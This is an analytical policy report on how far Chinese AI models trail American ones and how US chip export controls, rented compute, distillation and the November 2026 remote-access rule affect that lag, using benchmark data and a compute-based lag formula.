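Revising an index can change the gap without any change in the models. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Version 5 of the index gives 60 per cent of its weight to unpublished questions. On 8 December, the top Chinese model on that version, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (Huxiu, 2026). K3.1 Pro must therefore have lost at least eight points when the version changed. Huxiu puts the gap at 12 points a little over a month earlier, so probably most of the increase from 3 to 12 came from the new questions and only the increase from 12 to 18 came from new models.

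Percentage gaps are even harder to use, because they come from different scales and none of them converts into months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for March as 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent for June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index would be 28 per cent.

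To the extent that Chinese developers tune their models to benchmarks, the true lag is longer than public scores suggest, and the case for chip denial is stronger. But tuning can't fully explain why the measured gap is so small, because K3.1 Pro was still only four or five months behind when AISI tested it on newly built simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had even reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it.

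### A small lag beside a large compute gap

The puzzle is smaller for whole countries, because if the United States has five to nine times as much compute as China and methods improve tenfold a year, the lag formula predicts six to eight months, close to what CAISI measured. The formula fits the shorter lags from public benchmarks less well.

The comparison between companies is harder to explain. Huxiu cites a calculation that a leading American laboratory has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. A ratio of 36 implies a lag of about a year. Liang's own estimates of DeepSeek's lag go as high as that, but no independent test of its V4 model shows a lag that long.

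China's large number of developers may narrow the measured gap. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. A national lag compares only the best model from each country, and the best of a dozen competitors will usually be well ahead of the average one. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have all held the Chinese lead at some point since the start of 2025.

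American open models are a useful comparison because export controls do not restrict their developers. The best of them in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 175 days behind the leading closed models at release, almost three times the lag of K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies and makes its own AI chips. Having plenty of chips therefore does not guarantee a small lag, although Amazon may have used only a little of its compute on Ergo.

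### DeepSeek R1 and the cost of one training run

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the reaction wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to Gul. Many people took the release as proof that denying China chips had failed.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini at 137 and o1 at 143. Raschka measures R1's lag at 130 days, the time between the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024 and the release of R1. DeepSeek therefore reproduced a new kind of model in about four months.

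Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all, about a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. xAI's Grok 3 came out a month after R1 and scored slightly lower, though it took almost 90 times as much compute to train.

The reported cost was much less informative. Headlines gave it as under $6 million, a figure that really belonged to V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. It came from multiplying the chip-hours in the final training run by a rental price:

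2.8 million hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The $5.6 million figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final training run once somebody else has worked out how to do it. It left out the earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and data, as well as the price of the chips, which DeepSeek had bought rather than rented. It also left out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, although by Epoch's estimates that added only about 18 per cent to the compute. Experiments matter far more because they take up most of a typical developer's compute. If Dylan Patel's guess of 50,000 chips was right, DeepSeek's hardware would have cost over $1 billion at $25,000 a chip.

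R1 was also a poor test of chip denial. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which complied with the first export controls. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed, so the controls had not yet deprived DeepSeek of enough computing power for R1 to show the effects of chip denial.

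The timing may also have helped. Training models to reason was new, and the first large improvements needed little compute, so a shortage of chips mattered less than usual. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. But yaroslavvb finds an even smaller gap for V4 Pro in 2026, so the small gap at R1 was probably not a one-time result of lucky timing.

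### Efficient design

Chinese developers have become very good at getting capability out of limited compute. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). This gives it much of the knowledge of a huge model with about 4 per cent of the computation. Moonshot also changed the model's attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. Ordinarily each token draws on all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation in a text of a million tokens. In some of K3.1 Pro's layers, each token draws on only a selection of them.

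Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how much such improvements raise scores. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking used almost the same amount of training compute, but Kimi, released nearly ten months later, scored 5.7 points higher. That is about 7 points a year from better methods and data alone, half the pace of the leading American models over the same period. The estimate rests on one pair of models, and each score has a margin of error of two or three points. If this pair is typical, a developer whose compute never grew would keep improving but fall steadily behind the leading American models.

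Moonshot's latest progress fits this. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3, and that Moonshot attributes the newer model's gains to substantially more compute for reinforcement learning.

Chinese models may also no longer be cheaper to run. In spring 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Huxiu reports that by December GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 a task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. American developers evidently care about efficiency too, even though they have plenty of chips.

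Chip denial may have encouraged this work. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient inference and other ways of saving compute after the 2022 controls. They also find that developers made more of their own copies of public language-model code around major American policy announcements, with an increase of 0.143 copies per project per week for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. The timing suggests a link to American policy, but interest in language models was growing everywhere after 2022, and the study does not establish what caused the shift.

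Efficient design lets developers reach a given capability with fewer chips, which weakens the case for chip denial as a way to keep that capability from China. It weakens the case for chip denial as a way to preserve an American lead much less, because American developers can use the same methods.

### Distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it many requests, collecting the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. The answers can include worked reasoning, code and the steps an agent took to finish a job. Human experts would need a great deal of time to write such examples. This kind of work occupied half of DeepSeek's core researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

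Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of training data. If each contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 80 billion tokens, while developers pretrain their models on trillions. Distillation at this scale could not have supplied most of a model's knowledge. It could have improved the later stage of training, in which models learn to reason, write code and use tools, and where much recent progress has occurred.

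Outsiders can rarely prove that a particular model was distilled from another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder considers Kimi K3's weak hacking results consistent with that. Anthropic and OpenAI block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers could be weak at hacking even if it was strong at other tasks. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 much for hacking. K3.1 Pro's results in December favour this explanation, because Moonshot needed only three months to match a leading American model from June.

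Supporters reply that distillation also needs compute. A rough calculation shows that this is true of the student model but not of the distillation itself. Suppose Moonshot trained K3's base model on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess. That would take

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about 54 days on 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Training the finished model on 80 billion tokens of Claude's answers would add less than 0.3 per cent. A developer without chips has no student to teach, but one that can already build a large model gets the lessons almost free. Reinforcement learning on top of them costs much more, because of all the attempts it requires.

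Distillation supports the premise that compute matters, since it suggests, as Anthropic argues, that Chinese models would be further behind if they relied on their own research. But it weakens the claim that denying chips is the most effective policy. If training on American models' answers largely explains why Chinese models trail by less than the compute gap predicts, American companies could protect their lead more by checking who their customers are than Washington could by blocking another shipment of chips. Nobody has measured how far Chinese models would fall behind without distillation.

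### American chips and published research

Chinese developers also stay close because many of them still use American hardware. The H800s used for R1 were legal, and smuggled and rented chips have since grown to about half of China's compute. Of all the explanations for the small lag, this one supports chip denial most directly, because it means that chips have been getting through gaps in the policy, not that denying them is ineffective.

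If stopping the leaks took away half of China's compute, the American advantage would double. With methods improving tenfold a year, that would add a little over two months to China's lag under the lag formula. Extending the lag from six months to twelve would require the advantage to grow almost sixfold. The lead of one to two years that Anthropic hopes for therefore depends on ending distillation as well, or on compute mattering more than the formula assumes.

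Published research helps narrow the gap. A laboratory that reads about a successful method can skip the failed experiments behind it, and chip rules cannot prevent this. Jin and colleagues find that company researchers in both countries refer to models from the other, with only a modest preference for their own. American developers can learn as much from DeepSeek's papers as Chinese developers learn from Google's. Open publication therefore weakens the case for denying China chips to keep it far behind, although a developer that only follows published work will not take the lead.

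Some advantages are harder to read about or copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. This requires many paying customers and enough chips to serve them.

### Signs of a wider lag in late 2026

Several reports since November have suggested that China is losing ground. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed export controls, the state of Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the US government and American AI companies were both closing off methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

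A gap of nine months would be much larger than the three months Raschka measured in December, but close to the eight months CAISI measured in May. If Ahmed's figure is compared with a lag from public benchmarks, the apparent sharp change may come mostly from the difference in tests.

The firmest evidence of widening is the growth of the gap on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 to 18 points, because both figures apparently come from the same version of the index. According to Huxiu, the best American score rose by seven points in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one. But that is a short period, and American companies happened to release several major models during it. AISI, which has tracked the lag in hacking since 2025, concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held".

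The gap could plausibly widen further as AI agents take on more research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model has risen from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent, and that the average OpenAI researcher now gets 5.7 working days of effort from AI agents every day, up from half a day. Those agents run on chips, so if they do speed up research, a shortage of compute will slow Chinese laboratories' search for better methods as well as their training runs. The lag could then grow even if the ratio of American to Chinese chips stayed the same.

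The November rule on remote access cannot have affected the lag much, because the Chinese models in these comparisons finished training before it came into force. Any effect should begin to appear in models released during 2027.

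## What happened when chip access was cut or reopened

Washington has cut or reopened China's access to AI chips at least six times since 2022. The first five changes were poor tests of chip denial, because the compute that Chinese companies could use changed much less than the rules did. A larger change in compute should provide the best test, because it would let researchers compare the same companies with and without the chips. The sixth change, the November 2026 rule on remote access, may remove far more compute, but it is less than a month old.

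A before-and-after test works best when the supply of chips changes sharply and nothing else does. Each time, something else changed as well.

| Date | Change in access | What else happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington bans sales of the A100 and H100 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT the next month, and Chinese companies rush to build rivals |
| October 2023 | Washington extends the ban to the H800 | Nvidia brings out the H20, and smuggling grows |
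| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Smuggling is near its peak |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Washington approves sales of the H200 | Beijing withholds most import approvals |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

Training also takes months, so a developer that loses chips may still release a strong model that it mostly trained before the loss.

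### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 rule covered chips based on their arithmetic performance, whatever the speed of their links, and so included the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had fast memory but only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

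The tighter rule did not reduce the compute that China imported legally. By ChinaTalk's count, the H20s that Chinese companies bought had almost twice the total computing power of their H800s, because they bought almost 13 times as many of the weaker chip. But the rule shifted imports from chips better suited to training to chips better suited to inference, and it probably kept total compute well below what China would otherwise have imported. If even half of the 1.5 million H20s had been H100s, that half alone would have added about 750,000 H100e, more than a quarter of all the compute China could use at the end of 2025.

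Chinese developers went on using American hardware throughout. Epoch AI cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, when Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Epoch also found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had supplied China with nearly twice as much compute by the end of 2025 as the H800s and H20s combined.

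There is also no good baseline from before the controls. Most Chinese developers began to build large chatbots only after ChatGPT appeared, and Epoch's average lag of seven months covers 2023 to 2025, after the first ban. A fairly steady lag would be equally consistent with controls that had no effect and controls that stopped China from catching up.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025) summarises an interview from that month in which Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress considered the restriction overdue. Over a million H20s had gone to China in 2024. Fist wanted a government team to identify such bottlenecks six months ahead, before companies could build up stocks. In July the government changed course and promised to grant licences.

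At the 2024 rate of sales, a three-month ban would have withheld about

1 million × 0.15 ÷ 4 ≈ 38,000 H100e,

or 1.3 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for China at the end of that year. If methods improve tenfold a year, the lag formula implies that losing this much compute would set China back by less than two days. No benchmark could detect such a small effect.

The ban mattered more for inference. If each H20 counts as a full H100 there, three months of sales equalled about 6 per cent of China's capacity. Users might have noticed the loss at busy hours, but companies that had stocked up beforehand would have been less affected.

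The reversal was an equally weak test, because few chips reached China afterward. The Institute for Progress noted in December 2025 that Washington had approved the H20 only in limited quantities, and Beijing was discouraging purchases. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, almost seven months after the American model it matched, which was close to the average lag for the whole period.

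### H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. This looked like a much bigger change. The Institute for Progress rated the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20, and McGuire judged it far better for training than any other chip available in China. It also contained a recent type of high-bandwidth memory that the US barred China from buying separately.

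Besides the cap of half of American sales, the rule that followed in January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States and the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued in February that the sales would ease Chinese developers' shortage for a while but did not seem to be changing Beijing's push for Chinese chips.

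Access hardly eased for months. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but James reported that most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Most of those chips were meant for Hong Kong, which cannot supply the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

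By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, equal to six full allowances. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes that figure to two people familiar with the matter. Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, although technology companies wanted the chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it held some American licences.

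The stockpile is large. It equals about two thirds of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and about a fifth of what China could use at the end of 2025. Adding it to that 2.8 million H100e would, by the lag formula, shorten China's lag by

12 × ln(3.4 ÷ 2.8) ÷ ln 33 ≈ 0.7 months,

or about three weeks, where 33 is the yearly growth in effective compute if chips grow 3.3-fold and methods improve tenfold. Most of these chips never went to work, so the H200 approval cannot explain much of what Chinese developers achieved in 2026.

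### Why Beijing refused chips its companies wanted

Prices suggest that Chinese buyers were short of advanced chips, even though their government had turned away 600,000 of them. A mainland quote for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), and a university was buying two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. The server price was a quote, not a confirmed sale, and memory had become more expensive everywhere, but such prices are unusual for something in plentiful supply.

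Beijing could believe that its developers badly need chips and still keep American ones out for the sake of a national goal, such as guaranteeing Huawei customers. Its decision therefore doesn't show whether chips are the binding constraint, which depends on what developers could do with more of them. AsiaOne attributes the policy to a reluctance to rely more on American technology.

The refusal is better evidence of whether compute is decisive in the short run, or at least of whether Beijing thinks so. If Chinese leaders shared Anthropic's view that the contest could be settled by 2028, giving up two thirds of a year of Huawei's output would be strange. They may expect a longer contest, in which a domestic chip industry is worth more than a few weeks' progress now. They may also doubt that compute decides who leads. Beijing could be wrong on either point, and Rhodium Group argues that both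 governments underestimate the cost of the policies they prefer.

Another possibility is that Beijing could refuse the chips because its companies were renting chips abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, gives remote access as one reason Beijing felt less dependent on US shipments. If so, Beijing should become more willing to admit H200s now that renting is harder. Nvidia has stopped shipping, so the clearest test will be what happens to the chips in Hong Kong.

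In the autumn of 2026 Chinese policy was keeping out chips that Washington had licensed. Whatever the motive, this weakens the claim that American controls alone cause the compute gap. Granting more licences for the H200, or withdrawing them, would have changed China's compute little. American controls mattered more for Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars from China and which Chinese companies therefore had to smuggle or rent.

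### The November 2026 rule

Renting chips owned by others had become the main legal way for Chinese companies to use the best chips. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere, a requirement that American officials reaffirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Tan describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and how Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider.

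The rule came during a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, while under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and he returned on 23 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

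The rule is a licence requirement attached to the chips, as the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) shows. Some news reports wrongly describe it as a ban on serving Chinese customers. In the table below, "Chinese company" means any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

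| Who needs a licence | What triggers the requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips | Knowledge that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies significant compute | From 19 November 2026 |
| The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips | The data centre starts giving such access after the chips have arrived | From 19 November 2026 |
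| Data centres that gave such access before the rule | They want to continue | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Any buyer without an American headquarters or parent | From 19 November 2026 |

American companies in the five countries are exempt from the last requirement only if the seller reports the transactions. The commerce secretary can add more countries, and the department may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

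ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, but the rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November. The 90-day period applies only to existing services, and new shipments need a licence immediately. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit and a deadline of 19 January 2027 for public comments.

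"Significant" compute means anything above the 12-million-point threshold, which is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. By that measure INF Tech's cluster was about seven times over the limit and Tencent's about 50 times. If 760 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

A developer using chips within the threshold could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, but repeating Grok 4's would take more than half a century. The threshold therefore allows experiments and small models but not a leading model.

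The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to share work as a unified whole, as Morrison Foerster describes them. A Chinese company might try to stay below it by renting a small number of chips at each of many unconnected sites. It could use those chips for inference and small experiments, but would struggle to combine them for a large training run. Tan also expected customers to hide behind shell companies, and doubted that a bureau already stretched by physical exports could check them all. The rule leaves much of that checking to data centres and chip sellers, who have to find out who owns their customers.

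Two other features limit the rule's reach. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal, so a lenient administration could let much of the renting continue. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. This should let ByteDance and Alibaba keep running those services on foreign chips, but an operator may find it hard to tell whether the same chips are training a language model at night.

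Data centres inside the United States may remain a gap. Tan points out that selling chips to a company operating in America is not an export, so officials have few tools there. He warned that blocking only rentals from data centres abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover both foreign and American data centres.

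The rule does little to stop other companies from running Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps those models spread. An American cloud company that serves an open Chinese model to its own customers provides no compute to its developer. Denying China rented chips could therefore slow the development of new models more than the spread of existing ones.

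### How much compute the rule could remove

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the compute Chinese companies could rent abroad would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). That increase is twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. The projection is uncertain because ChinaTalk had already counted about 1 million rented H100e at the end of 2025. Unless renting stayed flat during 2026 while almost everything else in AI grew, either ChinaTalk's count was too high or the projection's starting point is too low.

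The same think tank expected rented chips to make up roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). That implies a total of about 8.4 million H100e. If the rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, 5.6 million would remain, and China's lag would grow by

12 × ln(8.4 ÷ 5.6) ÷ ln 33 ≈ 1.4 months.

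If it only stopped the growth in renting, the lag would grow by about three and a half weeks.

Both results are small given the attention the rule has received, and they may be underestimates. The formula treats every H100e alike, whereas Chinese companies have mostly rented Nvidia's best chips. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on data centres in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Under the same formula, a company that lost four fifths of its training chips would fall behind by five and a half months. The national figure is lower because other Chinese companies would keep their chips, and the best of them would set the national lag.

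The rule may also divert demand instead of removing it. Companies could buy more smuggled chips, pay more for Huawei's, or persuade Beijing to release the H200s. The stockpile in Hong Kong could replace about a fifth of the 2.8 million H100e that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be renting, if the companies found enough electricity to run it.

### The first weeks

Tencent reacted first. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China", whether a company leases capacity abroad or builds it. He expected the next version of the Hunyuan model to take longer, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). He was less worried about the long run, saying that Tencent was getting more out of each chip every year and that Chinese chips would gradually take over some of its inference. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年*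 (2026) summarized him as expecting a slowdown from which the domestic supply chain would recover.

Lau's warning is useful evidence about Tencent's plans, but a delay could have causes other than the rule. In August, three months before the rule, another senior Tencent executive, Tang Daosheng, wrote that a severe shortage of compute across the company had already slowed model training and products, Yicai reported. The next model is also meant to be much bigger, so it would take longer to train even with the same supply of chips. Tencent's researchers described that plan on 21 November, after the rule took effect, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

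Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Alibaba was still assessing the effects and had not yet cut the target. Its capital spending had risen 60 per cent, to 50.5 billion yuan, in the quarter before the rule. Alibaba also plans to train its next generation of models on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg broadcast. The same broadcast cited a report that Zhipu had delayed its next model because of the restrictions.

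Lenders and suppliers reacted too. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank, an investment bank. These reactions are stronger evidence than statements to shareholders, because the bankers and suppliers were giving up business, but they are still small. At $40,000 a chip, the loan would have paid for at most 12,000 chips. Even if each counted as three H100s, that would be less than 4 per cent of the compute Chinese companies were expected to be renting by the end of 2026.

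Chinese developers may still have as much compute today as they had in October. Data centres that already served them have until February to obtain a licence, so the law has not yet required any of them to cut off a customer. Most of the loss that Lau described as everyone "having less compute" is still to come. Chinese companies had rushed to secure Nvidia chips abroad before the rule, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Some of them may therefore start 2027 with more rented compute than they would otherwise have had.

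Two other shocks came in the same month as the rule. Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist, according to Rhodium Group. A supplier that halts deliveries to Malaysia may be reacting to the new licence requirement for that country, to the blacklist or to the prospect of prosecution. Evidence from the first weeks therefore shows that tougher enforcement as a whole unsettled the market, but not how much the restriction on renting contributed.

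### What 2027 could settle

The number of licences granted matters most at first. If officials approve most of the applications that arrive by February, Chinese companies will keep their rented chips and the rule will be no better a test than the H200 approval. Rental prices would give an independent check. If Chinese customers leave, rents for Nvidia chips should fall in Malaysia, where capacity would stand empty, and rise inside China. If neither price moves much, Chinese companies are probably still renting through intermediaries. A rise in unexplained server shipments from Malaysia to China would suggest that smuggling had replaced some of the lost capacity.

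Release dates will show any slowdown early. Tencent released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026, according to ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). A six-month gap would be clearly slower, although part of the delay would come from training a larger model.

A better test would compare developers that depend on rented chips with those that do not. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from their rivals. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted by EconoTimes, thinks DeepSeek may be better placed because it designs efficient models and already uses Huawei's chips. If Moonshot falls further behind the American leaders in 2027 while DeepSeek does not, the loss of rented chips is a likely reason. If both fall further behind by the same amount, the cause is more likely to be something that affects both, such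 as a crackdown on distillation or faster progress in the United States.

The predicted increase in China's lag, about six weeks, is much smaller than the difference between current tests, whose estimates of the lag range from two to eight months. Evaluators could detect it only by repeating the same unpublished tests on several models from each company. An increase of six months or more would be easier to detect and, if American progress and access to distillation had not changed much, would mean that the formula greatly understates the value of compute. If rented compute fell by a third and the lag stayed the same through the end of 2027, supporters of chip denial would have to explain what Chinese developers used in its place.

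China's response could end the experiment early. When the United States extended export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. Sun names rare earths as one way China might respond to the new rule. Xi Jinping is due to visit the United States in December 2026, and if the two governments make a similar deal, Chinese companies could be renting freely again before the first models trained under the rule come out.

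## Scenarios of how long a compute lead lasts and what it achieves

Anthropic believes closing the gaps in American policy could put American models one to two years ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. The elevenfold compute advantage it cites would by itself produce a lead of only about eight months. For a longer lead, American developers would have to keep their methods secret, or AI would have to speed up American research more than Chinese research.

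A scenario shows what would follow from a set of assumptions. It can expose a gap in the reasoning or show which assumption matters most, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true. Even short-term forecasts can be too fast in some respects and too slow in others. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. Yet by November 2026 the group thought that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

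### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Transformative AI arrives by 2028 in both of Anthropic's scenarios, but Washington prepares for it differently.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled and rented chips | Well-funded enforcement increasingly blocks them | Chinese developers keep using them |
| Controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter | Looser, or poorly enforced |
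| Distillation | Washington punishes and disrupts it | It continues |
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI | Spreads quickly in America and allied countries | Spreads faster in China's economy and army |
| World market | Chinese companies sell mainly to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, above all in poorer countries |

In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios, China would not match the models that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The scenarios differ in several policies at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much of that delay comes from denying China chips. American efforts to spread AI succeed in one scenario and Beijing's succeed in the other, but chip policy explains only part of either outcome.

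In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects that there are more than two possible futures. Chinese models could stay close to American ones without Beijing gaining the advantage, because China has often been slow to put new technology to use. Ding notes that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share. Companies also mix products from both countries. For example, Perplexity, an American start-up, offers subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

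Some of the conditions for the first scenario now exist. The November rule restricts remote access, and Nvidia has since stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). It also cites a Bloomberg report that some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which Washington had not approved for China, were running in at least two Chinese data centres linked to Megaspeed.

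### Where the elevenfold figure leads

Anthropic attributes the elevenfold figure to "one study", which it does not name. In a better-known estimate, the Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. That ratio would fall below four if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a chip from its Blackwell generation. Both ratios cover only one year's chips.

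ChinaTalk's count gives a figure much closer to Anthropic's. Without smuggled and rented chips, China had 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the United States had 72 per cent of the world's 20 million, the ratio would be

14.4 million ÷ 1.36 million ≈ 10.6

The unnamed study may have used another method, but 11 is a reasonable estimate of what full enforcement could achieve once the chips already smuggled into China wear out.

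With that ratio, and compute growing 3.3-fold a year on both sides, the lag formula gives a lead in months of

12 × ln 11 ÷ ln(3.3 × a),

where *a* is the yearly improvement in methods. The lead is 24 months if methods do not improve at all, 13 if they improve threefold a year and eight if they improve tenfold, the best current guess. Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months therefore fits a world in which methods improve slowly. It gives no calculation for the range, so the fit may be a coincidence.

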